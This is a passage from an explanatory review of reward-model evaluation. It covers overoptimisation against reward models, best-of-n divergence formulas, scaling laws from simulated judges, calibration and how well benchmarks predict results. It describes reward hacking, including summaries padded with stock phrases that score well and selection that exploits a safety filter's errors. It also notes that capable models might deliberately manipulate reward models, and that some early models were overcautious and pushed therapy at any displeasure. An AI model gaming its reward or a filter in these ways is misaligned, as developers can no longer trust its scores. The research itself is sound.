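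Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human votes needed. If people prefer one system 90% of the time, a judge that picks that system at random 90% of the time will agree with them on 82% of pairs. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the human votes, so using them doesn't reduce the number needed.

### When the platform chooses the comparisons

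Public leaderboards often use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next, so their comparisons are not a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the weighted correction to this case by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models. Without this adjustment, frequently compared pairs would have too much influence, and the ranking could be wrong no matter how many votes the platform collected.

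Votes alone can leave rankings very uncertain. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 29. In simulations, Sargent and colleagues cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. That figure isn't comparable to the label savings above, because it comes partly from choosing cheaper comparisons. They also proved that if the judge is imperfect, the platform must keep randomly choosing some comparisons for people to vote on.

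## What happens when answers are optimised harder against the reward model?

At first, people like the answers more. As selection or training pushes harder for a high score, the improvement slows, and past some point people may like the answers less even though the score is still rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The turning point depends on the reward model, and researchers can't find it from the reward scores alone.

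### What people thought of heavily optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation models by reinforcement learning against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with different penalties for moving away from the original model. Labellers compared each model's summaries with human reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the models with higher predicted preference rates had lower actual ones.

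The most extreme examples come from a model about 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". All eight published examples contain the phrase "negatively effecting", and most end with a plea for help. The summaries still give the rough gist of each post, but the model had learned a set of phrases that scored well whatever the post was about.

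The reward model's training data helps explain the failure. Of its roughly 47,000 comparisons, only about 2,600 included a summary from a reinforcement-learned model, and that model had moved just 1.8 nats. The most heavily selected summaries in the data came from best-of-63, at 3.2 nats. The team later added comparisons of summaries from models up to 19 nats away and trained a new reward model. A 1.3B model trained against the new reward model moved 18 nats, and people preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time. The paper reports results across the full range of penalties only for the earlier reward model, so it is unclear how much further the new data allowed optimisation to go.

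Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE with three reward models as ways of selecting summaries. For each post, they drew up to 2,048 summaries from a supervised model, kept the one that ROUGE or a reward model scored highest, and measured how often people preferred it to the reference summary. With ROUGE, the preference rate peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and it seemed to fall much faster after the peak.

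People judged summaries from best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to be about equally good when their average reward scores were the same, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further from the original model. The gain in reward score may therefore be a better scale than KL divergence for comparing the two methods.

### Using a held-out reward model as a warning

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) tested for overoptimisation without collecting new human labels. The team ran the split-data test mentioned earlier on comparisons of chatbot replies, with one reward model supplying the training reward and the other only scoring the results. The two models' average scores were close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were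 higher. Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimisation than smaller ones.

A growing gap between the two reward models' scores is good evidence of overoptimisation, but agreement is weaker evidence against it, because both models may make the same errors.

The team also had crowdworkers chat with versions of a model saved at different points in training and choose between their replies. The reward model had predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. But a significant part of the gap arose because the predictions and the human test used different conversations. The predictions used single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while in the human test the competing models wrote every reply. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came closer to their choices. A fair test of a reward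 model should therefore use the same questions and answers that people judge.

Bai and colleagues give another reason why predictions for heavily optimised models can be too high. If answer A scores 2 points above answer B, and B scores 2 points above answer C, A's 4-point lead over C may overstate people's preference for A, even if both 2-point leads are calibrated. A heavily optimised model's average lead over its starting point can be larger than the leads in most of the pairs used to check calibration.

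Overoptimisation can also affect answers to some questions before others. Some of Bai and colleagues' early models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that these models were overoptimised for harmlessness and underoptimised for helpfulness. An average score over all questions could hide such a problem.

### How far does best-of-n move a model?

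The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the ranks of the answers. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density is n uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities gives

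KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This puts best-of-4 at 0.64 nats, compared with the earlier figures of 3.2 nats for n = 64 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. WebGPT's human check went only up to n = 64, so it covered only fairly light optimisation.

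*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that the model never produces the same answer twice. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely. Selection can at most return the better one every time, which is a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

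The formula overstates the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For best-of-64, the error is below 0.1 nats if no answer has a probability above about 1 in 80,000. Paragraph-length answers should usually meet this condition unless the sampling temperature is very low, but short factual answers often won't.

Beirami and colleagues also show that when a reward model picks the best of n answers, it scores that pick above a single new answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 98.5% for n = 64. A reward model that assigned scores at random would also reach this figure, so reaching it is not evidence of quality.

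### Scaling laws from a simulated judge

Mapping overoptimisation in detail takes more comparisons than people can easily supply, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold reward model. This was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier OpenAI project, and its scores counted as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of answers to general instructions.
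2. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scores higher. The team keeps 10% of these for testing.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learn from the labels.
4. The team optimises answers against a proxy and tracks their gold scores.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

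R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The original model scores 0. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how soon they start to get worse. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone. The table shows these values for made-up coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

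| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

In this example, drawing 60,000 answers is hardly better than drawing four. The peak is broad, so stopping early loses little of the gain. Best-of-64 gets 99% of the maximum gain with less than half the answers needed to reach the maximum.

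Developers could in principle predict the peak from human comparisons at small values of n, but the estimate would be very uncertain unless people made many comparisons. Dividing the best-of-n formula by d gives the straight line α − βd, so measurements at two values of n are enough to estimate both coefficients. Suppose the scores in the table are log-odds of human preference, and people make 400 comparisons at n = 4 and another 400 at n = 64. The 95% interval for β would run from about −0.08 to 0.48, so developers could not tell whether a peak exists. With 10,000 comparisons at each point, the interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.26.

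#### How well the laws predicted new results

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold scores well in an experiment up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. They also tested how well the reinforcement learning formula extrapolated to higher divergences, but that was not a true advance prediction. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's scores.

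Larger proxies did better, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A 6B model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2B model because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on test pairs. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The threshold may be specific to this experiment, since Gao and colleagues mention that other OpenAI results contradict part of the finding.

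In the reinforcement learning runs, penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What a simulated judge cannot show

The gold model's scores can differ from human judgment. One question in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. The simulation counts this as an improvement, though most people would consider the second answer wrong.

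The simulation measures the gap between a proxy and the judge that labelled its training data, but not any gap between the judge's verdicts and what people want. If human labellers reward convincing but false answers, optimisation can make answers worse in a way the simulation would not detect. Gao and colleagues call this the simulation's main limitation.

The gold model and the proxies also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that people would not. The gold model's labels were always consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. If each human label matches the consensus 84% of the time, as in the simple model of WebGPT's labellers, a rough calculation suggests that developers would need about twice as many labels to learn the same amount. The threshold would then rise from 2,000 comparisons to over 4,000, still well below WebGPT's 16,000.

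Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may break down for models that are. They mention visually similar curves with WebGPT, which is some reason to expect the same pattern with long answers, but they give no figures.

### Why do the predictions fail?

#### Selection on noise

Part of a winning answer's lead comes from random error in its score. In the bell-curve case described earlier, the share that comes from quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. That share is the same at every score, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. This kind of noise explains why gains are smaller than predicted, but not why answers get worse.

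#### Heavy-tailed errors

Answers can stop improving if very large errors are common enough. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how this depends on the error distribution's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose half of a model's answers are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and the score is the quality plus a random error. If p is the error's probability density, the chance that an answer with score s is good is p(s − 1) / [p(s − 1) + p(s)]. The table gives this chance for errors that follow a bell curve, a Laplace distribution (whose tails shrink by a constant factor per point) and a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

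| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, an error of 4 is far rarer than an error of 3, so an answer that scores 4 is almost certainly good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, because an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99. As n grows, the quality of the best-of-n answer then moves back towards that of an answer picked at random.

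Even normally distributed errors in the reward model can do harm if they are larger for bad answers. The highest scores then go mostly to bad answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues produced this result in a simulation where the reward model still ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly. The danger seems realistic for long answers, since a fabricated answer may look either obviously wrong or unusually convincing, while sound answers are likely to get more consistent scores.

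Gui and colleagues suggest checking which case applies by plotting the logarithm of the share of bad answers that score above each level. The line keeps getting steeper for a bell curve, becomes straight for a Laplace distribution and flattens out for a heavy tail. People would first have to identify the bad answers.

#### Answers unlike the training data

Optimisation also leads to answers that the reward model has never learned to judge. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main cause of the falling gold scores in their experiment. In their example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may learn that longer is better without limit. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The general-purpose reward model described earlier, which made answers much longer and lowered their human ratings, looks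 like a case of this.

Bai and colleagues had the reward model compare two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing the answer. The other, which people had written to test the model, was a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the second, possibly because it had learned only from answers written by language models.

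*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers improved best-of-n selection. The method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts them poorly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so the method lowers its score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased with ordinary best-of-n, but kept rising with the adjusted scores.

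### How often does best-of-n fail in practice?

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, increasing n always helps, always hurts, or switches once between the two. The paper calls the point where answers stop improving and start getting worse the hacking threshold.

Gui and colleagues trace the shape of the curve to how good the answers are at each score rank. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers that outscore a share u of the model's output, the expected quality of a best-of-n answer is

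V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is the same density as in the KL calculation. At n = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of answers, so scoring errors in that 1% can be enough to make best-of-64 fail, as in the earlier example of padded answers. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q(u), so if quality rises with rank everywhere, increasing n never lowers V(n).

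In their main simulations, Gui and colleagues increased n up to 512. Best-of-n kept improving with bell-curve errors and never clearly declined with Laplace errors, but it did decline with the heaviest tails. With a t-distribution of 30 degrees of freedom, whose tails are only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, best-of-n was still improving at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Performance that rises up to the largest n tested could therefore still fall at larger n.

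Later tests used real reward models on tasks where a program can check the answers. In the largest test, 13 reward models chose among 32 answers per question on five tasks, making 65 combinations of model and task. In six of these, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score were worse than the average answer. One reward model improved results when choosing between two answers, but then lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by the time it was choosing among 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). Three others made results worse as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from, and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32 answers.

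Another test used 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems, one of them GSM8K. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline in correctness when given both the question and the answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* found a decline on GSM8K, so the task alone doesn't determine whether best-of-n fails. When one reward model was given only the answer, correctness on the harder set peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. But the decline was no longer clear when the researchers kept the usual chat format and only masked the question, so the change of format may have contributed to it.

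These failures were predictable from a sample of checked answers. Gui and colleagues used half the data to measure the quality of the top-scored answers and, where it was below average, to choose a limit on n. When tested on the other half, the limit raised correctness in the six bad combinations by 9.2 points compared with always using n = 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the new measure at predicting where a limit would help (0.972 against 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but accuracy alone doesn't show at which n the failures start.

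It is unclear how far these results apply to long answers, whose quality no program can check. A developer would need people to rate them, and a random sample would include few of the high-scoring answers that matter. To decide whether to go beyond n = 64, the developer could more efficiently have people rate answers from the top 1% or 2% of scores and check whether quality still rises with score.

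Selection can also exploit a safety filter's errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard answers a learned filter flags as unsafe and then pick the highest-scoring of the rest. If the filter accepts some unsafe answers and the reward model scores them highly, a larger n makes the system more likely to pick one of them.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

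One way to delay the decline is to keep updating the reward model. Developers optimise for a while, have people compare the new answers, retrain the reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total is

R = k × (d/k)[α − β ln(d/k)] = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra rounds add βd ln k to the gold score, so four rounds would add 0.83 when β = 0.2 and d = 3. The gain cannot continue indefinitely, because the formula doesn't hold over very short distances. Fresh comparisons also don't change α, so they don't reduce the ordinary noise in the scores.

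To test the idea, Bai and colleagues trained two chatbots in the same way, each using about 44,000 comparisons. The first used only comparisons from the initial data collection. The second used equal shares from that collection, one that used best-of-n and one that used reinforcement-learned models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the available data correctly ranked 74% of held-out pairs from the initial collection, 70% from the best-of-n collection and 67% from the reinforcement learning collection. Accuracy on the initial collection would therefore have overstated how well the reward model ranked answers from the optimised models.

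## Does accuracy on human-labelled pairs show that a reward model will be useful?

Accuracy on human-labelled pairs only partly shows that a reward model will be useful. Reward models that rank more pairs correctly tend to select better answers in best-of-n sampling, but models with similar accuracy can give quite different results. Accuracy is a weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show whether predicted preference rates are right, so calibration needs a separate check.

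### How accuracy grew in WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, using from an eighth of the training comparisons to all of them. Doubling the number of comparisons raised pairwise accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4 points, though this trend was noisier.

At these rates, doubling the number of comparisons would raise accuracy as much as making the reward model about 23 times larger. Going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, nearly eight doublings, would add only about 3 points. Doubling the comparisons again would add 1.8 points, but it would take 16,000 more comparisons, or about 2,700 hours of work.

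Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any reward model can become. Nakano and colleagues plotted their results next to two human baselines, one for a single person and one for several people combined. The 73% agreement between labellers is a rough estimate of the single-person baseline.

As with agreement rates, leaving out ties raises accuracy. A reward model that is right on 74% of the pairs with a winner would score 69% if ties made up a fifth of all pairs and earned half credit.

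### Accuracy varies by subject

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between subjects. Li and colleagues tested the two reward models from *DualEval* on the same human votes from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena. One was Arena's private 32-billion-parameter model, trained on over five million human preferences. The other was a public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series. The table shows how often each model picked the answer the human voter preferred, leaving out ties.

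| Subject | Pairs | Arena's model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The gap on specialist knowledge is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three gaps are not. Arena's model may have had an advantage, since it probably learned from votes by similar users. A developer whose users have different tastes might see a smaller gap.

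Li and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 18 language models and compared the rankings with Arena's public leaderboards, which come from human votes. For Arena's reward model, the Spearman correlations were 0.85 on coding, 0.86 on mathematics and 0.87 on specialist knowledge. For the Skywork model, they were 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25.

Reward models with similar accuracy did not rank systems equally well. The Skywork model was right on 70.8% of mathematics pairs and Arena's on 71.5% of specialist pairs, but their ranking correlations were 0.54 and 0.87. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ. Systematic error is a likely explanation, since adding more questions won't correct a reward model that always overrates one system's style.

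### How to check calibration

Researchers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort held-out pairs into bins by the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, as they do when computing the expected calibration error. They then plot the average prediction in each bin against the share of pairs in which people did prefer that answer.

A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The table shows an invented reward model whose score differences are all twice as large as they should be, tested on an equal number of pairs at each of three gaps.

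| Difference in scores | Predicted preference | Observed preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |

This model's accuracy is 64%, the average of the last column. Its average prediction is 74%, and its expected calibration error, the average gap across the three rows, is about 11 points. Halving every score would remove all of the calibration error without changing the accuracy.

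The example also gives a quick test of calibration. A calibrated model's average predicted probability for the answers it favours must equal its accuracy. A large gap proves miscalibration, but a small one doesn't rule it out, because overconfidence on some pairs can cancel out underconfidence on others.

Miscalibration matters for some uses of a reward model and not others. Halving all scores to correct overconfidence never changes which of 64 answers scores highest, so best-of-n works just as well without the correction. But the correction can change a forecast of the preference rate a lot. If the best-of-64 answers led by 1.5 points on the uncorrected scale, the model would predict an 82% preference when the true figure was 68%. In reinforcement learning, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the original model, so an overconfident reward model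 can lead to more optimisation than the developer intended.

Correcting the scale takes fewer labels than improving accuracy, but 500 labelled pairs like those in the table would still leave the right multiplier (0.5) uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.65. Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. With 100 pairs in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an expected calibration error of around 4 points from chance alone.

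The diagram must use human votes. Li and colleagues report calibration errors of only 0.01 to 0.03 for *DualEval*'s predictions about pairs of open-ended answers. But they compared those predictions with probabilities calculated from the reward model's own scores, after dividing the scores by their standard deviation. The low errors show that the ranking system reproduced those probabilities well. They aren't evidence that people would prefer the favoured answers as often as predicted.

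### Does higher accuracy lead to better answers?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this in a simulation without human judges. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading arguments.) They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the judge in place of humans, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs of judge and proxy.

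For each pair, the team measured how often the proxy ranked answers from RewardBench, a widely used reward model benchmark, in the same order as the judge. They then optimised a language model against the proxy and calculated

share of possible gain = (judge's score after optimising for the proxy − starting score) / (judge's score after optimising for the judge − starting score)

If optimising directly for the judge raises the judge's score by 2 points, and optimising for the proxy raises it by 1.5, the share is 0.75.

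More accurate proxies usually did better. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the share of possible gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. But proxies with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different results, and the most accurate proxy was often not the best.

Real reward models may be harder to tell apart by accuracy. The ten models differed mainly in how much random noise their training labels contained, and random noise lowers accuracy on almost any set of pairs. Real reward models also differ in their systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, which may appear on only some pairs.

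Calibration barely predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n, where the scale of the scores doesn't matter, and 0.06 for PPO.

#### Which pairs make the best test?

The subject of the test questions mattered for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. A developer of a question-answering system should therefore be wary of an overall benchmark score that includes coding and mathematics. Matching the category did not reliably help for PPO, where the correlation between accuracy and results on mathematics was 0.15.

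The most informative test pairs also depended on the method: a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-n, but one of the best answers and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because PPO changes the model's answers more, so the reward model has more high-quality answers to rank.

Ranking five answers per question instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the team held the number of simulated human comparisons fixed, extra answers still helped for best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded when that number was small. Extra answers gave no significant advantage for PPO.

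#### What accuracy would mean if errors were simple

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if quality and error were independent and both followed bell curves. Let s be the real share of a winning answer's lead, as defined earlier. Wen and colleagues solved the relation numerically, but it also has an exact form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

Under the same assumptions, best-of-n achieves a fraction √s of the improvement that a perfect scorer would achieve with the same number of answers.

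| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the winner's lead (s) | Improvement compared with a perfect scorer (√s) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Even a reward model with 60% accuracy would deliver almost a third of the possible improvement. A model with 70% accuracy would deliver 59% of it, and adding the 1.8 points of accuracy that WebGPT gained from doubling its comparisons would raise that share to 63%. Accuracy here means agreement with true quality on random pairs of answers from the same model. Agreement with single human labels would be lower.

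In this simple case, a developer using a reward model for best-of-n would need to know only its accuracy. The experiments did not follow the formula closely. Scores from the judge with no reversed labels hardly fell as optimisation increased. Scores from a judge with 15% of its labels reversed fell clearly for nearly all the proxies, including some that were about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Random error alone would not cause such a fall, so the proxies must also have had other kinds of error.

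### Can a better benchmark predict the results?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for predicting how reward models perform on questions where the best answer depends on the user. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wants from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these wishes and one that avoided meeting them. The reward models tested saw only the question and the answers, and none got more than 76% of pairs right in any subject.

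A reward model could get some of Ma and colleagues' pairs right by recognising general quality. They state that the two answers in each pair differ only in how well they fit the user, but their human ratings don't quite support this. On a five-point scale, the preferred answers averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55.

To test the benchmark's predictions, the team used six reward models to choose among 16 answers from a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then graded the chosen answers against each user's list. Its preferences had matched human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the team had written the two answers in each pair to be very different, and 16 answers from one small model are likely to be harder to tell apart.

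Accuracy on the new benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results, compared with 0.09 for each of two earlier personalised benchmarks. The correlations with results after PPO were 0.37 for the new benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for the earlier two. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform.

The evidence is much too weak for that. With only six reward models, a random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.26 or more about a third of the time, and 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues respond to the small number of models by pointing out that each accuracy comes from around a thousand pairs. This makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the comparison still includes only six models.

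One model, InternLM2-1.8B, accounts for most of the mismatch. It had the lowest average accuracy of the six (54%) but came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, the best-of-16 correlation would be 0.70. Removing a model after seeing the results is not a fair test, but the change shows that the original correlation is weak evidence.

InternLM2-1.8B may have done well on the task because it required different skills from the benchmark. The benchmark's pairs are mostly well-written answers that differ in how well they suit the user. Answers from a very small model probably differ more in basic quality, and a reward model could rank them on that without any information about the user.

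All six reward models improved the small model's answers when used for best-of-16 sampling. When the team used them for PPO training without a penalty for moving away from the original model, two of the six made the answers worse. Those two reward models had each ranked about two thirds of the benchmark's pairs correctly.

#### Testing qualities separately

A different approach is to test whether a reward model can recognise particular qualities in an answer. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on its internal features to predict human ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In a test with two possible labels, the classifier for one small reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, was 91% accurate on complexity but only 55% accurate on harmlessness. A pairwise test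 with few harmful answers would miss this weakness.

Huo and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with results after PPO. However, a classifier can find information in a reward model that doesn't affect the scores it gives. Ordinary chat models did nearly as well on the benchmark as some reward models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.2% on the easier version, while a reward model built on Llama 3 8B averaged 76.1%. The benchmark is therefore better for finding abilities that a reward model lacks than for confirming that it uses the ones it has.

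### Why can an accurate reward model teach slowly?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n. Such a model orders all answers by their true quality, so the candidate it scores highest is also the best one.

Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. The further an answer scores above the average for the model being trained, the more training raises its probability. If the answers that model usually writes all get almost the same score, training has little signal to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

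An invented example shows both effects. Suppose a language model writes weak, fair and good answers equally often, and almost never writes gibberish. Reward model A ranks all four kinds correctly but gives the three common ones nearly the same score. Reward model B scores weak answers above fair ones. Both use a scale from 0 to 2.

| Answer | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
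| Gibberish | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 0 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Fair | 1 | 1.99 | 0.5 |
| Good | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With best-of-4, the selected answer has an average quality of 1.79 with A and 1.62 with B, compared with 1 for a single answer. B does worse when none of the four answers is good and it picks a weak one over a fair one.

At the start of reinforcement learning, B is far better. If training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, the average quality initially rises at a rate of

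Σ p² × (quality − average quality) × (score − average score)

where p is an answer's probability and the sum covers all the answers. The rate is 0.002 with A and 0.111 with B, so quality rises 50 times as fast with the less accurate reward model. Stretching out A's scores between 1.98 and 2 would solve the problem, provided that those small differences reflect quality and not noise.

The paper proves a general version of this result. It measures the spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers the language model currently writes. The time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least a constant times V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can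 train one language model quickly and another slowly.

#### What happened in the experiments

To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people to judge "true" quality. The team made one of the training reward models perfectly accurate but low in variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. True quality rose significantly more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the training questions, one imperfect reward model worked better than training on ArmoRM's scores directly. With longer training, imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner, and some could make answers worse.

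The team then measured how well different properties predicted the rise in true quality after one pass. Across six reward models, the Spearman correlation was 0.71 for reward variance, 0.20 for accuracy on the language model's own answers, and −0.54 for accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.83. Six is again a small number, and including the deliberately compressed model makes accuracy look like a worse predictor than it would among ordinary reward models.

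High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested. Training with it produced the largest gain in the reward model's own scores, but true quality did not rise correspondingly because those scores were inaccurate.

The two simulations led to different conclusions about which answers to measure accuracy on. In the first experiment, a reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs of those answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the language model in training, and reward models like this worked poorly for training language models. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the optimised model's own answers as test pairs. The way each team made its reward models probably explains the difference. Wen and colleagues added random label noise,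 which lowers accuracy by a similar amount on all kinds of answers. The other team varied which answers the reward models learned from, so the models' accuracy differed from one kind of answer to another. Commercial reward models usually learn from answers by many different models, which makes the other team's setup more realistic.

### Which measure suits which use?

Developers use reward models for several purposes, and the most informative check is different for each.

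| Use | What to check |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Accuracy on pairs of answers from the model that will write the candidates, especially high-scoring ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on the same kind of pairs, and the spread of scores across that model's answers, with both repeated as training changes the model |
| Predicting a preference rate | Calibration on pairs that compare the two systems in question |
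| Ranking several systems | Agreement with a human ranking of similar systems |
| Declining to answer below a minimum score | The share of good answers above that score, across many questions |

General benchmarks are still useful for shortlisting reward models. The final choice should be based on human judgements of the answers that each one selects or trains a model to write. Wen, Ma and *Good Teacher* used another model to grade those answers in their simulations, so their correlations don't measure how well accuracy predicts what people will prefer.

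## How well do reward models judge long answers and research reports?

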